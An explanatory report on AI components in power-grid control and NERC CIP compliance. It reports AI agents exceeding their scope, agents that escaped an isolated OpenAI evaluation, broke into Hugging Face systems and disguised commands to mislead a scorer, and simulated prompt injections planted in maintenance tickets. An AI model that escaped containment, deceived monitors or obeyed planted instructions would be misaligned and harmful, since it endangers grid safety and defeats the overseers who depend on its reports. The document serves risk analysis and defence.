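# Authentication and Operational Guardrails for AI in Critical Energy Systems

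## What does it mean to let AI act on the grid?

An electricity grid connects power stations to consumers through lines and transformers, and generation has to match consumption at every moment. When they differ, the frequency of the alternating current moves away from its nominal value, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. A large enough deviation causes generators and consumers to be disconnected. Utilities and grid operators maintain the balance with operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. Much of this technology has run automatically for decades, and utilities have recently begun to connect AI components to it. An AI component is any machine-learned model, or software built on one, that a utility links to its control environment, which consists of the control rooms, networks, servers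 and field controllers it uses to operate its equipment.

A model that predicts tomorrow's demand and a program that opens a circuit breaker both count as AI on the grid, but they need very different safeguards. Knowing how operators control a grid helps to tell such cases apart.

### The layers of control

Engineers often describe industrial control as a stack of levels called the Purdue Model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sorts AI uses by these levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries. The middle column below adds typical grid equipment.

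| Purdue level | On a grid | AI uses that CISA lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: field devices | Circuit breakers, transformers, voltage and current sensors | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Protective relays, remote terminal units, programmable controllers | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator displays | Early signs of equipment trouble |
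| 3: site-wide supervision | Archives of past measurements, support for operators | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate planning and administration | Language models and agents for office workflows, joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Measurements travel up this stack and commands travel down. A sensor in a substation measures a voltage, and a remote terminal unit passes the value to the SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition), which gathers readings from the whole territory. In the control room, an energy management system, which spans levels 2 and 3, uses these incomplete and noisy readings to produce a state estimate of voltages and flows. It also computes what would happen if a given line or generator failed. An operator reads the results, decides what to do, and sends a command back through SCADA to a controller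 in the substation, which moves the breaker. Statnett's *Using data to handle intra zonal constraints in the upcoming balancing market* (2022) describes how control center staff in Norway balanced the system before automation, by watching it continuously and instructing flexible producers and consumers to raise or lower their power.

The levels also run at very different speeds. When a short circuit occurs, a relay detects it and a breaker typically clears it within about a tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to approve the action. Frequency control is slower. In Switzerland, primary control has to balance frequency within half a minute, while secondary control starts within a few seconds of a signal from the grid operator and typically finishes after 15 minutes, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Private funding puts Switzerland’s largest grid-stabilising ‘megabattery’ into action*. Dispatch,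 which sets each power plant's output, works in steps of minutes, and operators plan switching hours or a day ahead.

These time scales limit which AI actions a person can review before they reach the equipment. An operator has time to review a switching plan for tomorrow afternoon, but a relay trips too quickly for anyone to review. The time scales also limit which software is suitable. CISA warns that AI systems may miss the strict timing requirements of OT, and that this matters more when the AI takes part in control. A language model that needs several seconds to answer is too slow for fault protection.

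### Four authority levels

The Purdue level shows where a component sits but not how far its output travels before a person looks at it, which matters more for safety. A rough scale of authority has four steps.

Some AI components only read data and produce information. A load forecast, the standard example, gives operators an estimate of tomorrow's demand and changes nothing by itself. Other components recommend actions, such as opening a switch in a substation to steer power away from an overloaded line, but leave the switching to operators. A component with authority to act after human approval also prepares the command, such as a new setpoint for a generator (the output it should hold), and sends it once an operator approves. Finally, a component may act alone within fixed limits. A voltage controller can adjust transformers and switch capacitors all day without approval, provided it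 stays within the voltage band and the number of operations that engineers set beforehand.

The scale is a simplification, and Nordic balancing does not fit it neatly. Statnett's *Confirmation of mFRR EAM go live March 4th 2025* announced that the grid operators of Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Finland would replace 60-minute manual balancing with 15-minute automated balancing. Fingrid (2024), the Finnish operator, had described the steps in a presentation on the trial runs. Each operator forecasts the imbalance in each of its bidding zones, and the forecast becomes a request for balancing energy. An optimization program then picks the best bids across the region, given the available grid capacity, and the chosen plants receive activation orders. The cycle repeats every 15 minutes, and during the trials it ran with no human operator in the loop. Faster reserves cover forecast errors.

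Here, a forecast of system imbalance activates power plants. By contrast, Elia's *Documentation of the methodology used for the system imbalance forecasts* (2022) describes machine-learning forecasts of the same quantity that the Belgian operator publishes every minute, for the current quarter-hour and the next. Those forecasts affect the grid only if somebody reads them and acts. A forecast's authority depends on what the next program does with it, whether a learned model or a conventional formula produces it. A utility that classifies a model by its output alone will get its level of authority wrong.

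The scale also doesn't measure how much damage an AI system could do. A controller that acts alone on one rural feeder can do less damage than a bad recommendation to a national control room. "Human approval" can mean an engineer's careful study or a reflexive click, and whether operators can keep up with what they approve is a hard question.

### Rules, learned models and language models

Ben Kroposki directs the Power Systems Energy Center at the US government's National Laboratory of the Rockies. In slides titled *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, he points out that the energy industry has used AI for decades, starting with the if-then expert systems of the 1980s. This history is less reassuring than it sounds, because "AI" covers at least three different mechanisms.

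In conventional automation, engineers write the rules that the system follows. CISA's examples are ladder logic (the diagrams that program many industrial controllers) and some safety instrumented systems, which bring a process to a safe condition when it leaves its limits. A relay with a fixed current threshold trips at that threshold every time. Engineers can test each branch of its logic, and when it operates incorrectly, they can usually trace the problem to a wrong setting or a broken part.

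Predictive machine learning replaces the written rule with a relationship that an algorithm fits to past data. Engineers often cannot identify the rule by inspecting the model, and it becomes less accurate as conditions move away from the training data, a problem known as model drift. But its output is narrow, such as a demand forecast in megawatts, which operators can compare with actual demand the next day. After thousands of comparisons, they know how large the errors tend to be and on what kind of day they grow, at least for conditions that have already occurred.

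Large language models, which generate text in response to a prompt, offer neither the readable rule nor the single number to score. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, start from the training objective. The model assigns a probability to a sequence of words or word fragments *w*₁ … *w*_T as a product over positions:

p(*w*₁ … *w*_T) = ∏ p(*w*_t | *w*₁ … *w*_{t−1})

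Training raises the probability that a language model assigns to the sequences in a large body of text. The formula for that probability does not include Kirchhoff's laws, which govern how current divides in a network, or the temperature at which a line sags. The model can therefore produce a dispatch schedule that looks reasonable but breaks a physical limit. The schedule will come in the same confident prose as a correct one, and an operator cannot tell which is correct without rerunning a conventional solver. CISA adds that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

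In an AI agent, such a model controls a sequence of steps. It plans, calls tools or issues commands, reads the results and continues. It can try far more actions than a relay, which has only two positions, so long experience with automation does not carry over to agents. Forty years of records on relay failures contain no information on how often an agent will choose a bad sequence of actions in a situation nobody specified in advance.

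Rojas and colleagues propose a design in which the language model interprets the request and selects tools, a trusted solver does all the arithmetic, and a separate check decides which results reach the operator. In their case study on contingencies (the loss of a line or generator), an agent built this way repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut total limit violations by 52.3%. The design can do useful work, but 22 cases remained unrepaired even with a trusted solver, and this was a research exercise, not a live grid. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. It places their typical use at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the control network. This guidance is not binding, but it fairly describes where most utilities stand.

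### What operators run today

Forecasting is the best-documented production use of AI on the grid. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) is unusually clear about which tools are in use and which are only ideas. ERCOT uses two machine-learning tools, one to forecast how much energy the system's batteries hold and the other to forecast the consumption of large flexible loads. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. They average the results of seven models, and a neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Staff use the results to identify and analyze issues in the market.

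ERCOT was still developing a second application, which looks for wrong prices in the real-time market. It would replace a rule-based check that had left some errors undetected for more than six months. Language models that suggest actions to operators in an emergency appear in the paper only as a potential use. The obstacles ERCOT names include scattered and incomplete data, a staff hired more for knowledge of power systems than of machine learning, and security standards that restrict its use of cloud computing. Other utilities are also turning to AI. According to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper is working with Google on AI-driven forecasting.

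A few European control rooms have gone on to use software that recommends actions. TenneT, the transmission operator in the Netherlands and part of Germany, uses GridOptions, a program that proposes ways to relieve congestion. Many of its proposals are switching actions, which reroute power over existing lines. *GridOptions tool* explains that these cost little compared with other remedies, and that software can search many combinations that operators have never tried. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* places GridOptions and similar deployed tools in an "assistance mode", in which information flows only from program to operator.

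It is less clear how widely such tools are used. NESO, the British system operator, found switching optimizers "partially developed and operational" at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the US. That phrase covers both trials and production systems, so 13 is best read as an upper bound on the finished systems in its survey. NESO also calls the technology early-stage.

The clearest example of AI acting after human approval is a laboratory prototype shown in Kroposki's slides. It sorts through control-room alarms, which can reach 1,000 an hour, and then gives the operator yes-or-no proposals to restart a communication link, rerun a power-flow calculation, or redispatch generation. The operator approves each with the same keystroke, although rerunning a calculation changes nothing on the grid and redispatching generation changes the output of power plants.

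Related work in the US is also at the research stage. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services will use the laboratory's operations center to test AI tools for grid operators. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* lists a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for distribution systems among the projects that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026. Such an award funds research and gives little indication of when a utility will connect the result to its systems.

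The strongest case of AI acting alone comes from Switzerland, where the national grid operator, Swissgrid, corrects imbalances by buying control energy, which is extra generation or reduced consumption. Staff used to choose and activate this energy themselves. Swissgrid (2026) reports that its Optimizer Autopilot now determines how much is needed, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without human approval. The tool went into operation between January and May 2025. Swissgrid first uses a slower reserve, still called "manual" because people used to trigger it, and keeps the fast automatic reserve for critical situations (Swissgrid, 2026). Operators keep an overview and regularly check the results.

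The Optimizer began as a decision aid, but control-room staff hardly used it, partly because using it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate, then removed the manual step altogether, so operators no longer had to consult the tool. That may well have been the right decision for a routine task with a measurable result, but the evidence comes from Swissgrid itself, which also describes the tool's practical use so far as a "pilot application". Swissgrid's public descriptions give no limit on how much energy the software may activate and do not explain how an operator takes back control. CISA's later advice to "limit active control" of OT by AI without a human in the loop discourages such a design but does not rule it out.

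Fingrid's *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR) in Q1/2026* (2025) reports that frequency quality in the Nordic power system improved significantly during 2025. It lists automated balancing as one contributor, alongside shorter trading intervals and fast batteries, so nobody can yet say how much of the improvement came from automation.

Chinese announcements describe larger systems but are vaguer about how much authority the AI has. According to Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026), the Yalong River Hydropower Development Company launched an AI platform in July 2026 for a 10-gigawatt complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants. The platform covers forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading. A company official said that it cut the time needed to forecast river inflow and plan operations from one or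 two hours to about ten minutes, and raised forecast accuracy by around 5 percent. Xinhua, the state news agency, does not report whether the platform dispatches the plants itself or drafts a plan for people to release, which is the fact most needed to judge its safety. The AI agent that China Southern Power Grid (2026) demonstrated at a conference only wrote a distribution planning report, which took it ten minutes.

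None of these accounts describes a language model that sends commands to live equipment. The best-documented system that does act on the grid, Swissgrid's, performs one bounded task on a time scale of minutes.

### Identity, permission and safety

Once a component may send commands, a utility has to consider authentication, authorization and safety separately for each command. Authentication establishes that a person, device or program is who or what it claims to be. Authorization determines what that sender may do. Safety concerns whether carrying out the command now could injure people, damage equipment or cut off supply. CISA similarly uses "safety" only for physical harm and "security" for the protection of information and information systems.

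Suppose two parallel lines are a city's only supply. Each can carry 500 megawatts, and together they are carrying 700. An AI agent with a valid certificate and permission to switch both lines sends a command to open one for maintenance. The control system confirms the agent's identity and finds the action on its list of permitted operations. The breaker opens, all 700 megawatts shift to the other line, a relay disconnects that line to keep it from overheating, and the city loses power. The same command would have done no harm at three in the morning, with the lines carrying 400 megawatts. The agent's certificate and permissions are the same in both cases and only the load differs, so the utility also has to check the command against the state of the network at the moment of switching.

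## What can go wrong when AI can send commands?

In the example of the two parallel lines, the agent had a valid certificate and the right permissions, and the city still lost power because nobody checked the load. A harmful command can also start with an earlier problem, such as a poor forecast, an invented fact, a false measurement or a sentence in a maintenance ticket. The remedy depends on the cause. If a corroded sensor gives false measurements, the operator has to fix the sensor rather than retrain the model, but that fix would not stop an agent from following a forged work order.

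CISA's list of ten risks of AI in operational technology (OT) mixes causes, such as poor data, with effects, such as unnecessary downtime, and management burdens, such as regulatory compliance. Sorting failures by where they start makes it easier to trace how an error reaches the equipment.

### Wrong and outdated predictions

If a demand forecast is 1,000 megawatts too low, the operator schedules too few power stations. Demand then exceeds generation, frequency falls, and reserve plants have to fill the gap. If the reserves run out, relays disconnect customers to stop frequency falling further. Where people turn the forecast into a schedule, someone may notice that the number looks wrong, but Nordic-style automated balancing gives nobody that chance.

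CISA gives a milder example, a fictional model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk CISA names is that the utility replaces equipment too early. A missed failure would be worse, since the generator would break down in service. The example also requires false alarms to be rare, and a model tuned that way will usually miss more real failures.

Model drift produces errors that grow slowly, for example as homes on a distribution line add rooftop solar. Voltage normally falls with distance from the substation. A controller trained before the panels were installed may estimate that voltage at the far end is too low at midday, when solar power has actually raised it. The controller then raises the voltage at the substation, the voltage at the far end exceeds its limit, and the solar inverters there disconnect. The error on any one day may be too small to notice, so utilities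 have to monitor for drift deliberately.

RAND, a US research organization, warns that AI could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or another event that its training data barely covers. Average accuracy hides this problem, because a forecast can be excellent on 360 days of the year and fail on the five when reserves are thinnest. CISA also expects recovery to take longer because engineers often cannot see why a model failed.

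### Invented facts

Language models can produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. On a grid, a model might wrongly report that a line has 200 megawatts of spare capacity or that a breaker is open. If an agent then shifts power onto the line, the conductor can overheat and sag into trees, causing a short circuit, unless a relay disconnects the line first. If a repair crew relies on the false breaker report, someone may touch live equipment.

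Rojas and colleagues propose leaving the calculations to a trusted solver, and the US government's Argonne National Laboratory does this in its agent system GridMind. This approach works well against bad arithmetic but less well against bad inputs. If the agent gives the solver an invented breaker position, the solver returns a precise answer for a grid configuration that doesn't match the real one. The solver also tests only the remedies the agent submits, so a better one can be missed.

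The harm from false information depends heavily on how much authority the AI has. An engineer who reads a false line rating in a report can look up the real one. An agent that acts alone uses the false rating in its next step, and by the time a person sees it, several commands may depend on it.

### False measurements

Bad measurements can black out a whole island even without AI. The Rio Times' *Puerto Rico Blackout Traced to Loose Wiring* (2026) summarizes findings by outside experts hired by the grid operator. The island's energy regulator adopted those findings. At 5:23 a.m. on 31 December 2024, a fault struck a high-voltage cable at a switchyard on the south coast. The protection system cleared it in 97 milliseconds, which should have ended the incident.

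But the voltage-measuring equipment had loose and corroded ground connections and sent the relays readings of zero volts for about two seconds. The relays disconnected four healthy lines. Their power shifted to lower-voltage lines, one of which sagged into vegetation six minutes after the first fault and tripped. Generators began to trip too, frequency collapsed, and the island lost power. According to the experts, the protection models had allegedly used more than twice the real cross-section for this line's conductor since 2007.

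An AI component connected to the same instruments would have received the same zeros. It might have done better than the relays by comparing the zeros with readings from elsewhere on the island, or it might have done worse, because a relay controls one line and an agent may control fifty substations. An attacker can also falsify measurements. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) showed on a simulated distribution grid that falsified measurements can mislead both an agent and the runtime gate that checks its commands.

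### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore place an instruction in a maintenance ticket, an email or a vendor's bulletin that an agent will later read. CISA lists this risk as prompt injection. If the agent follows the instruction, it sends the command with its own valid certificate, so the command passes authentication without the attacker having to steal a password.

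In Xia's simulations, a planted note led language-model agents to approve requests that would have pushed voltage over its limit. In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), teams of language models operated a simulated nuclear control room. Hostile messages led them to lose a critical safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of attack sessions, depending on the model.

The success rate of such an attack at a utility is unknown because it depends on what the agent reads and who can edit that material. An agent may also be misled without an attacker, for example by following an outdated switching procedure that somebody forgot to delete.

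### Excess permissions and agents that exceed their scope

An AI agent's permissions rarely cause an error, but they limit how much damage it can do. A utility might give a report-writing agent an engineer's account because creating a new one takes weeks. The agent only needs to read past measurements, but the account can also switch breakers, so an invented fact or a planted instruction can cause the agent to switch one. Purchased equipment can also bring wide access. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work.

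An agent's scope is the task the utility has assigned it, while its permissions are what the utility's systems allow it to do. An agent can exceed its scope without exceeding its permissions, for example by switching a second line that nobody mentioned to make the first action work. It can also get past the technical limits, as happened to OpenAI in July 2026.

According to andmagazine's *Part 2*, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment it had meant to isolate. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into production systems of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. Nobody had told them to attack the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and Redwood Research later estimated that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI did not detect the activity until 19 July.

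The incident is more useful as evidence about containment: OpenAI, a leading AI developer, built a barrier that failed, and noticed only six days after the break-in had ended. It did not involve a grid, and it is weak evidence of how likely a maintenance-planning agent is to break out, because OpenAI had set its agents to work on attacks. The investigators also found that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had disguised which command they were running. The agents did this to mislead an automated scorer, not people, but a utility that relies on an agent's own account of its actions would have the same problem.

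### When many companies use AI

A utility can test its own AI component thoroughly and still miss problems that appear only when other companies' systems respond to it. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, studied such effects at RAND with a simulated game between two kinds of companies. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which supply groups of consumers, choose how much to take. Each company pursues its own payoff, and the researchers track the welfare of the whole system:

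Φ = Σ U(Pᵢ) − Σ C(Pⱼ) − λ · |demand − generation|

U is the benefit that aggregator *i* gets from taking power Pᵢ, and C is the cost to generator *j* of producing Pⱼ. Demand includes line losses. The penalty λ is large enough to make every company care about a mismatch.

At each step the program picks one company at random and lets it choose a new power level, unless a simulated network fault has cut it off. Companies usually choose well but not always. The probability that a company chooses option *a*, which would bring it the payoff u(*a*), is

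Pr(*a*) = exp[T · u(*a*)] / Σ exp[T · u(*a*′)]

The sum runs over all the options the company considers, and a higher T makes the company more likely to pick the best one. A company with AI considers every feasible power level, while one without AI considers only levels close to its current one.

The researchers gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve companies of each kind, and in two further settings to six companies of one kind only. They ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps. With few AI-enabled companies, welfare rose slowly to near zero, the best value on this scale. With more AI-enabled companies, welfare rose faster, but more runs then fell toward a much worse state, at about −4.5 million. In the baseline runs, where every company considered all options, no run that settled in that state left it.

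A company without AI can change its output only a little at a time, so its mistakes are small and the next company can make up for them. A company with AI can jump from one end of its range to the other. If it wrongly jumps by 200 megawatts and its neighbors can move by only 10 megawatts at a time, they need twenty correct moves to undo the mistake. Meanwhile, another company with AI may make a jump of its own. Companies without AI act as a buffer against these mistakes, but the buffer shrinks as more companies adopt AI.

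When AI-enabled companies could choose only nearby options, the slide disappeared. Welfare settled at about −970,000, far better than the bad state but well short of the roughly −15,000 that the system reached with only a few unrestricted AI users. The other abilities tested (faster decisions, more reliable communications, and a better chance of picking the best option) caused no comparable slide. The result therefore supports limiting how far an AI component may move equipment in one step more than it supports keeping AI off the grid.

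The argument is not yet strong. The study is a working paper without formal peer review, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. The paper is also inconsistent about where the trouble starts. Its text describes six AI users of each kind as fast and fairly stable, but cites the plot with three as support. The main runs changed one ability at a time, so they do not show whether better choices by an AI would offset the risk of giving it more options. The model also leaves out overloaded lines and outages, so a fall in welfare does not represent a blackout. RAND's summary for general readers, which describes thousands of simulations of "a working power grid", makes the exercise sound more realistic than it was.

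The mechanism is plausible all the same, and CISA independently lists a higher risk of cascading failure when AI couples actions more tightly.

### The public record

Press coverage up to early December 2026 appears to contain no report of an AI component causing a grid disturbance. POWER's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic): Blackouts in 2025* (2026) sorts 15 major blackouts into seven categories, including extreme weather, physical infrastructure failures, and cascades that began with operations or maintenance. None of the categories is AI, but a faulty AI controller could fall under "protection or control system malfunction". Grid regulators' disturbance files or AI incident databases may also contain cases that newspapers missed.

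First explanations of an outage are often wrong. After Sri Lanka's nationwide blackout of 17 October 2026, suspicion fell on the country's large share of solar power. pv magazine's *Coal plant failure, not solar PV, triggered Sri Lanka's latest blackout* (2026) reports that the preliminary investigation instead traced the blackout to a coal unit whose output dropped from 187 to 5 megawatts within 450 milliseconds.

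In November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft's office software, US air traffic control and other services, though not the grid. *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the US Homeland Security secretary blamed AI as the likely cause, citing one unnamed contact in the tech industry. *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause of its outage and that the Federal Aviation Administration found no evidence of an AI-related cause for the air traffic failure. The preliminary findings pointed to a software defect at Microsoft and unstable telecommunications equipment at the FAA. These findings are better evidence than the secretary's claim because they rest on an examination of the systems that failed.

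The absence of accidents is also weak evidence of safety when the extent of AI use is unknown. Connecticut's attorney general told the state's utility regulator that utilities there use AI, but that the extent is not publicly available, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities in September 2026 to report on their AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that officials described this as one of the first efforts of its kind in the country. Few AI components have authority to act on the grid, so the absence of accidents so far is roughly what one would expect whether or not they are safe.

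### The comparison with people and relays

Supporters of AI in the control room can point out that the grid already fails without it. In Puerto Rico, conventional relays disconnected healthy lines. In Wyoming, poor communication during maintenance cut off 250,000 homes and businesses and knocked out a coal-burning unit in November 2025, according to a report described in *Wyoming authorities call on Rocky Mountain Power to explain role* (Bleizeffer, 2026). Operators' work is also getting harder. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* cites Vikas Singhvi of EPRI, the electric industry's research institute, as saying that operators face more data and faster change, often with less experience of novel conditions. OATI sells software to grid operators and has an interest in that conclusion, but few people in the industry would dispute it.

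Leaving AI out can also have drawbacks. In a model of one bitterly cold week in Europe, RAND researchers found that AI that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. With more reserves, operators have to disconnect customers less often.

The objection is right that an AI component only has to send fewer harmful commands, or less harmful ones, than the person or relay that would otherwise do the same task. This is hard to show. Suppose that operators make a harmful switching error once in 10,000 actions (an invented figure). If the AI had the same error rate *p*, the probability of seeing *n* actions without an error would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That probability falls below 5% when *n* reaches about 30,000, so the utility would need about that many error-free actions before it could say with reasonable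 confidence that the AI does better.

A program that balances the grid every 15 minutes makes about 30,000 decisions in ten months. An agent that proposes one switching plan a day would need 82 years to make as many proposals. Evidence can therefore accumulate quickly for narrow, frequent tasks such as balancing, but not for rare emergencies, where the case for AI has to rest on simulation and expert judgment.

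Counting errors also leaves out how far they spread. A flawed model update can, in a single day, affect every utility that installs it, whereas a tired operator affects one control room for one shift. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can also distract operators and lead to further mistakes, so a fair comparison has to count the errors of the AI and the operator together.

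## What do North American rules require?

North America has no reliability standard written specifically for AI. The mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards still apply to an AI component in a control room because they cover the computers and networks it runs on. They determine who may access this equipment and how a utility must protect it. The standards were written with human users in mind, so some requirements suit AI agents better than others.

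A transmission control center is the site from which a company runs its high-voltage lines. An AI agent there might draft switching plans and, once an operator approves a plan, send the commands through SCADA.

### Who makes and enforces the rules

In the US, section 215 of the Federal Power Act allows the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, to certify one organization to develop and enforce reliability standards. FERC certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit. NERC drafts the standards with the industry, and they become binding in the US only if FERC approves them. Six regional entities do much of the monitoring and enforcement on NERC's behalf, and FERC leads some audits itself. Canadian authorities adopt NERC's standards under their own laws.

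The duties fall on registered entities, the companies that NERC has registered as owners, operators or users of the bulk power system. The developer of an AI model usually isn't one. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), a staff report, cites NERC's rule that a registered entity "remains solely responsible for compliance" even when a contractor does the work. One utility had hired a contractor to keep its firewall rules up to date, but the contractor didn't, and unnecessary connections stayed open. The auditors faulted the utility for not checking the contractor's work.

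The utility must produce the evidence for every requirement that the agent has to meet, even if only the vendor knows how the model works, and the utility pays any penalty.

### CIP-002: does the component count?

CIP-002 requires a utility to identify its BES Cyber Systems. BES stands for bulk electric system, which broadly means equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. A BES Cyber System consists of one or more BES Cyber Assets. A BES Cyber Asset is a programmable device whose loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment or systems that the grid needs to run reliably.

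The switching agent's server clearly qualifies, since a wrong breaker command takes effect in seconds. A server that forecasts next week's demand normally doesn't. A tool that only recommends switching actions during live operation is harder to classify, because bad advice has no effect until an operator follows it, but that may happen within a minute. The definition does not mention human approval, so a utility that leaves such a tool out should be ready to explain why bad advice could not cause harm in time. The utility also cannot argue that spare equipment would prevent the harm, because the definition excludes redundancy from consideration. For example, if two parallel lines serve a city, the utility may not argue that the second line would carry the load.

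A component that passes no commands to the grid can still come under the rules because of its location or the job it does.

| AI component | Classification | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that sends switching commands | BES Cyber Asset | Misuse can affect the grid within 15 minutes |
| Forecasting server on the same protected network | Protected Cyber Asset | It shares a network with a BES Cyber System and takes the highest impact rating found there |
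| Model that screens logins or looks for intruders | Electronic access control or monitoring system | It controls or monitors access to BES Cyber Systems |
| Office assistant that can search control-network diagrams | Usually none, but the diagrams may be BES Cyber System Information | An intruder could use the diagrams to gain access |

The second row matters most to utilities that consider forecasting harmless. If they put the forecasting server next to SCADA, they have to protect it in much the same way.

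The utility then rates each system as high, medium or low impact. Under the current version of CIP-002, systems at a transmission operator's control center rate at least medium, so the requirements that follow apply to them. For a center that controls power plants, the medium rating starts at 1,500 megawatts within one interconnection (a region whose grids are synchronized). FERC staff found that some companies had left small generators out when adding up their capacity. Some of these companies ran more than 500 such generators, with a combined capacity above 1,700 megavolt-amperes, a unit close to megawatts.

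Dividing plants among several operators can also hide how much generation is controlled from one place. According to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, FERC's auditors found parent companies or contractors that controlled plants for several operators from a single location. Together the plants met the medium-impact criteria, but each operator had rated its own systems low-impact. FERC did not link this finding to AI, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI vendor that dispatches batteries for ten small operators from one server.

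In March 2026, FERC approved 11 revised CIP standards on virtualization, the practice of running several virtual machines on one physical computer, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. The current term "Cyber Asset" refers to programmable electronic devices, including their hardware, software and data. This definition is hard to apply when a model and a SCADA server share one physical computer. The revised standards will add terms for virtual machines and the hardware beneath them, which helps a utility decide which machine to classify. The agent is still software on a machine under these terms, not a user with duties of its own.

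FERC also approved CIP-002-8, with a revised definition of "control center". But auditors will keep using the older versions for now. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that NERC's 2027 oversight plan still lists CIP-002-5.1a, CIP-004-7 and CIP-005-7.

### CIP-004: who has access?

CIP-004 is the standard that most clearly assumes the user is a person. Before someone gets electronic access to a medium- or high-impact system at a control center, the utility has to train them, confirm their identity and check seven years of criminal records. Under Requirement R4, the utility grants access according to need, checks every quarter that each person with access has an authorization on file, and reviews at least every 15 months whether accounts have more privileges than necessary. When somebody leaves, R5 requires the utility to remove their remote access and unescorted physical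 access within 24 hours. R6 sets similar rules for BES Cyber System Information, meaning information that could help someone gain unauthorized access or otherwise threaten the system.

An agent cannot attend training and has no criminal record to check, so the most workable reading is that the training and background-check requirements apply to the people who instruct or administer it. The utility would then keep training, background and authorization records for each engineer who can give the agent a task or change its settings. It would also include the agent's account in the 15-month review of privileges.

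This reading doesn't cover people who influence the agent indirectly. A contractor who writes maintenance tickets but has no account on the control system could still steer the agent by prompt injection. CIP-004 exists to restrict that kind of influence, but the utility's list of authorized people would still match its accounts, so an auditor comparing the two would find nothing wrong.

Revocation has a similar problem, because R5 is triggered by a change in somebody's employment. When the engineer who set up the agent leaves, the utility must remove the engineer's access, but the agent's certificate keeps working. The privilege review should eventually catch the unneeded agent account, possibly 15 months later. Utilities already have difficulty revoking people's access. GRC Report's *Federal Review Finds Strengths & Weak Spots in Utility Cybersecurity Programs* mentions several earlier FERC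 audits that found gaps in verifying and revoking access.

### What FERC's auditors found in 2026

FERC staff addressed AI tools in their *2026 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits*, released on 13 October 2026. The third lesson covers access to BES Cyber Systems and their information through what the report calls "super intelligence" tools. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, the examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

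Auditors found that companies were increasingly embedding these tools in environments subject to CIP. The companies generally had them under control but handled the tools' access in different ways. Staff linked the lesson to R4, R5 and R6 of CIP-004-7 and gave companies points to consider under CIP-005, CIP-007, CIP-011 and CIP-013.

Staff cited the requirements on authorization, revocation and access to information, but not the training and background checks in R2 and R3. This supports the reading that an AI tool is a route by which people gain access, rather than a kind of employee. However, the report is not a ruling and creates no new standard, and some of its recommendations go beyond what the standards require. The audits also covered only "several" companies, so they are weak evidence of how common such tools are across the industry.

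R6 can apply to an office AI assistant that has no connection to SCADA. Suppose a utility keeps diagrams of its control network in a shared folder, which the assistant searches through its own account. An unauthorized employee asks how a substation connects to the control center, and the assistant summarizes the diagram. R6 applies to individuals who can both obtain and use the information, as this employee now can. The problem is smaller if the assistant searches only what each employee could already open, but it then makes every folder with overly broad permissions much easier to find.

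An approval can also become outdated without anyone at the utility filing a request. Ampyx Cyber points out that vendors add features to installed software, service accounts gain permissions, and models change behind the same product name. It recommends reopening the access decision when, for example, a tool that could only read gains the ability to write or execute. If an update lets the tool control more equipment or more sites, the utility should also revisit its CIP-002 classification. This is a consultancy's advice and not FERC's, but the second step follows fairly directly from the 15-minute test. An advisory tool that starts sending commands has become a different thing in CIP-002 terms, even if its name and its server stay the same. (CIP-010, on configuration changes, governs how the update itself gets tested and approved.)

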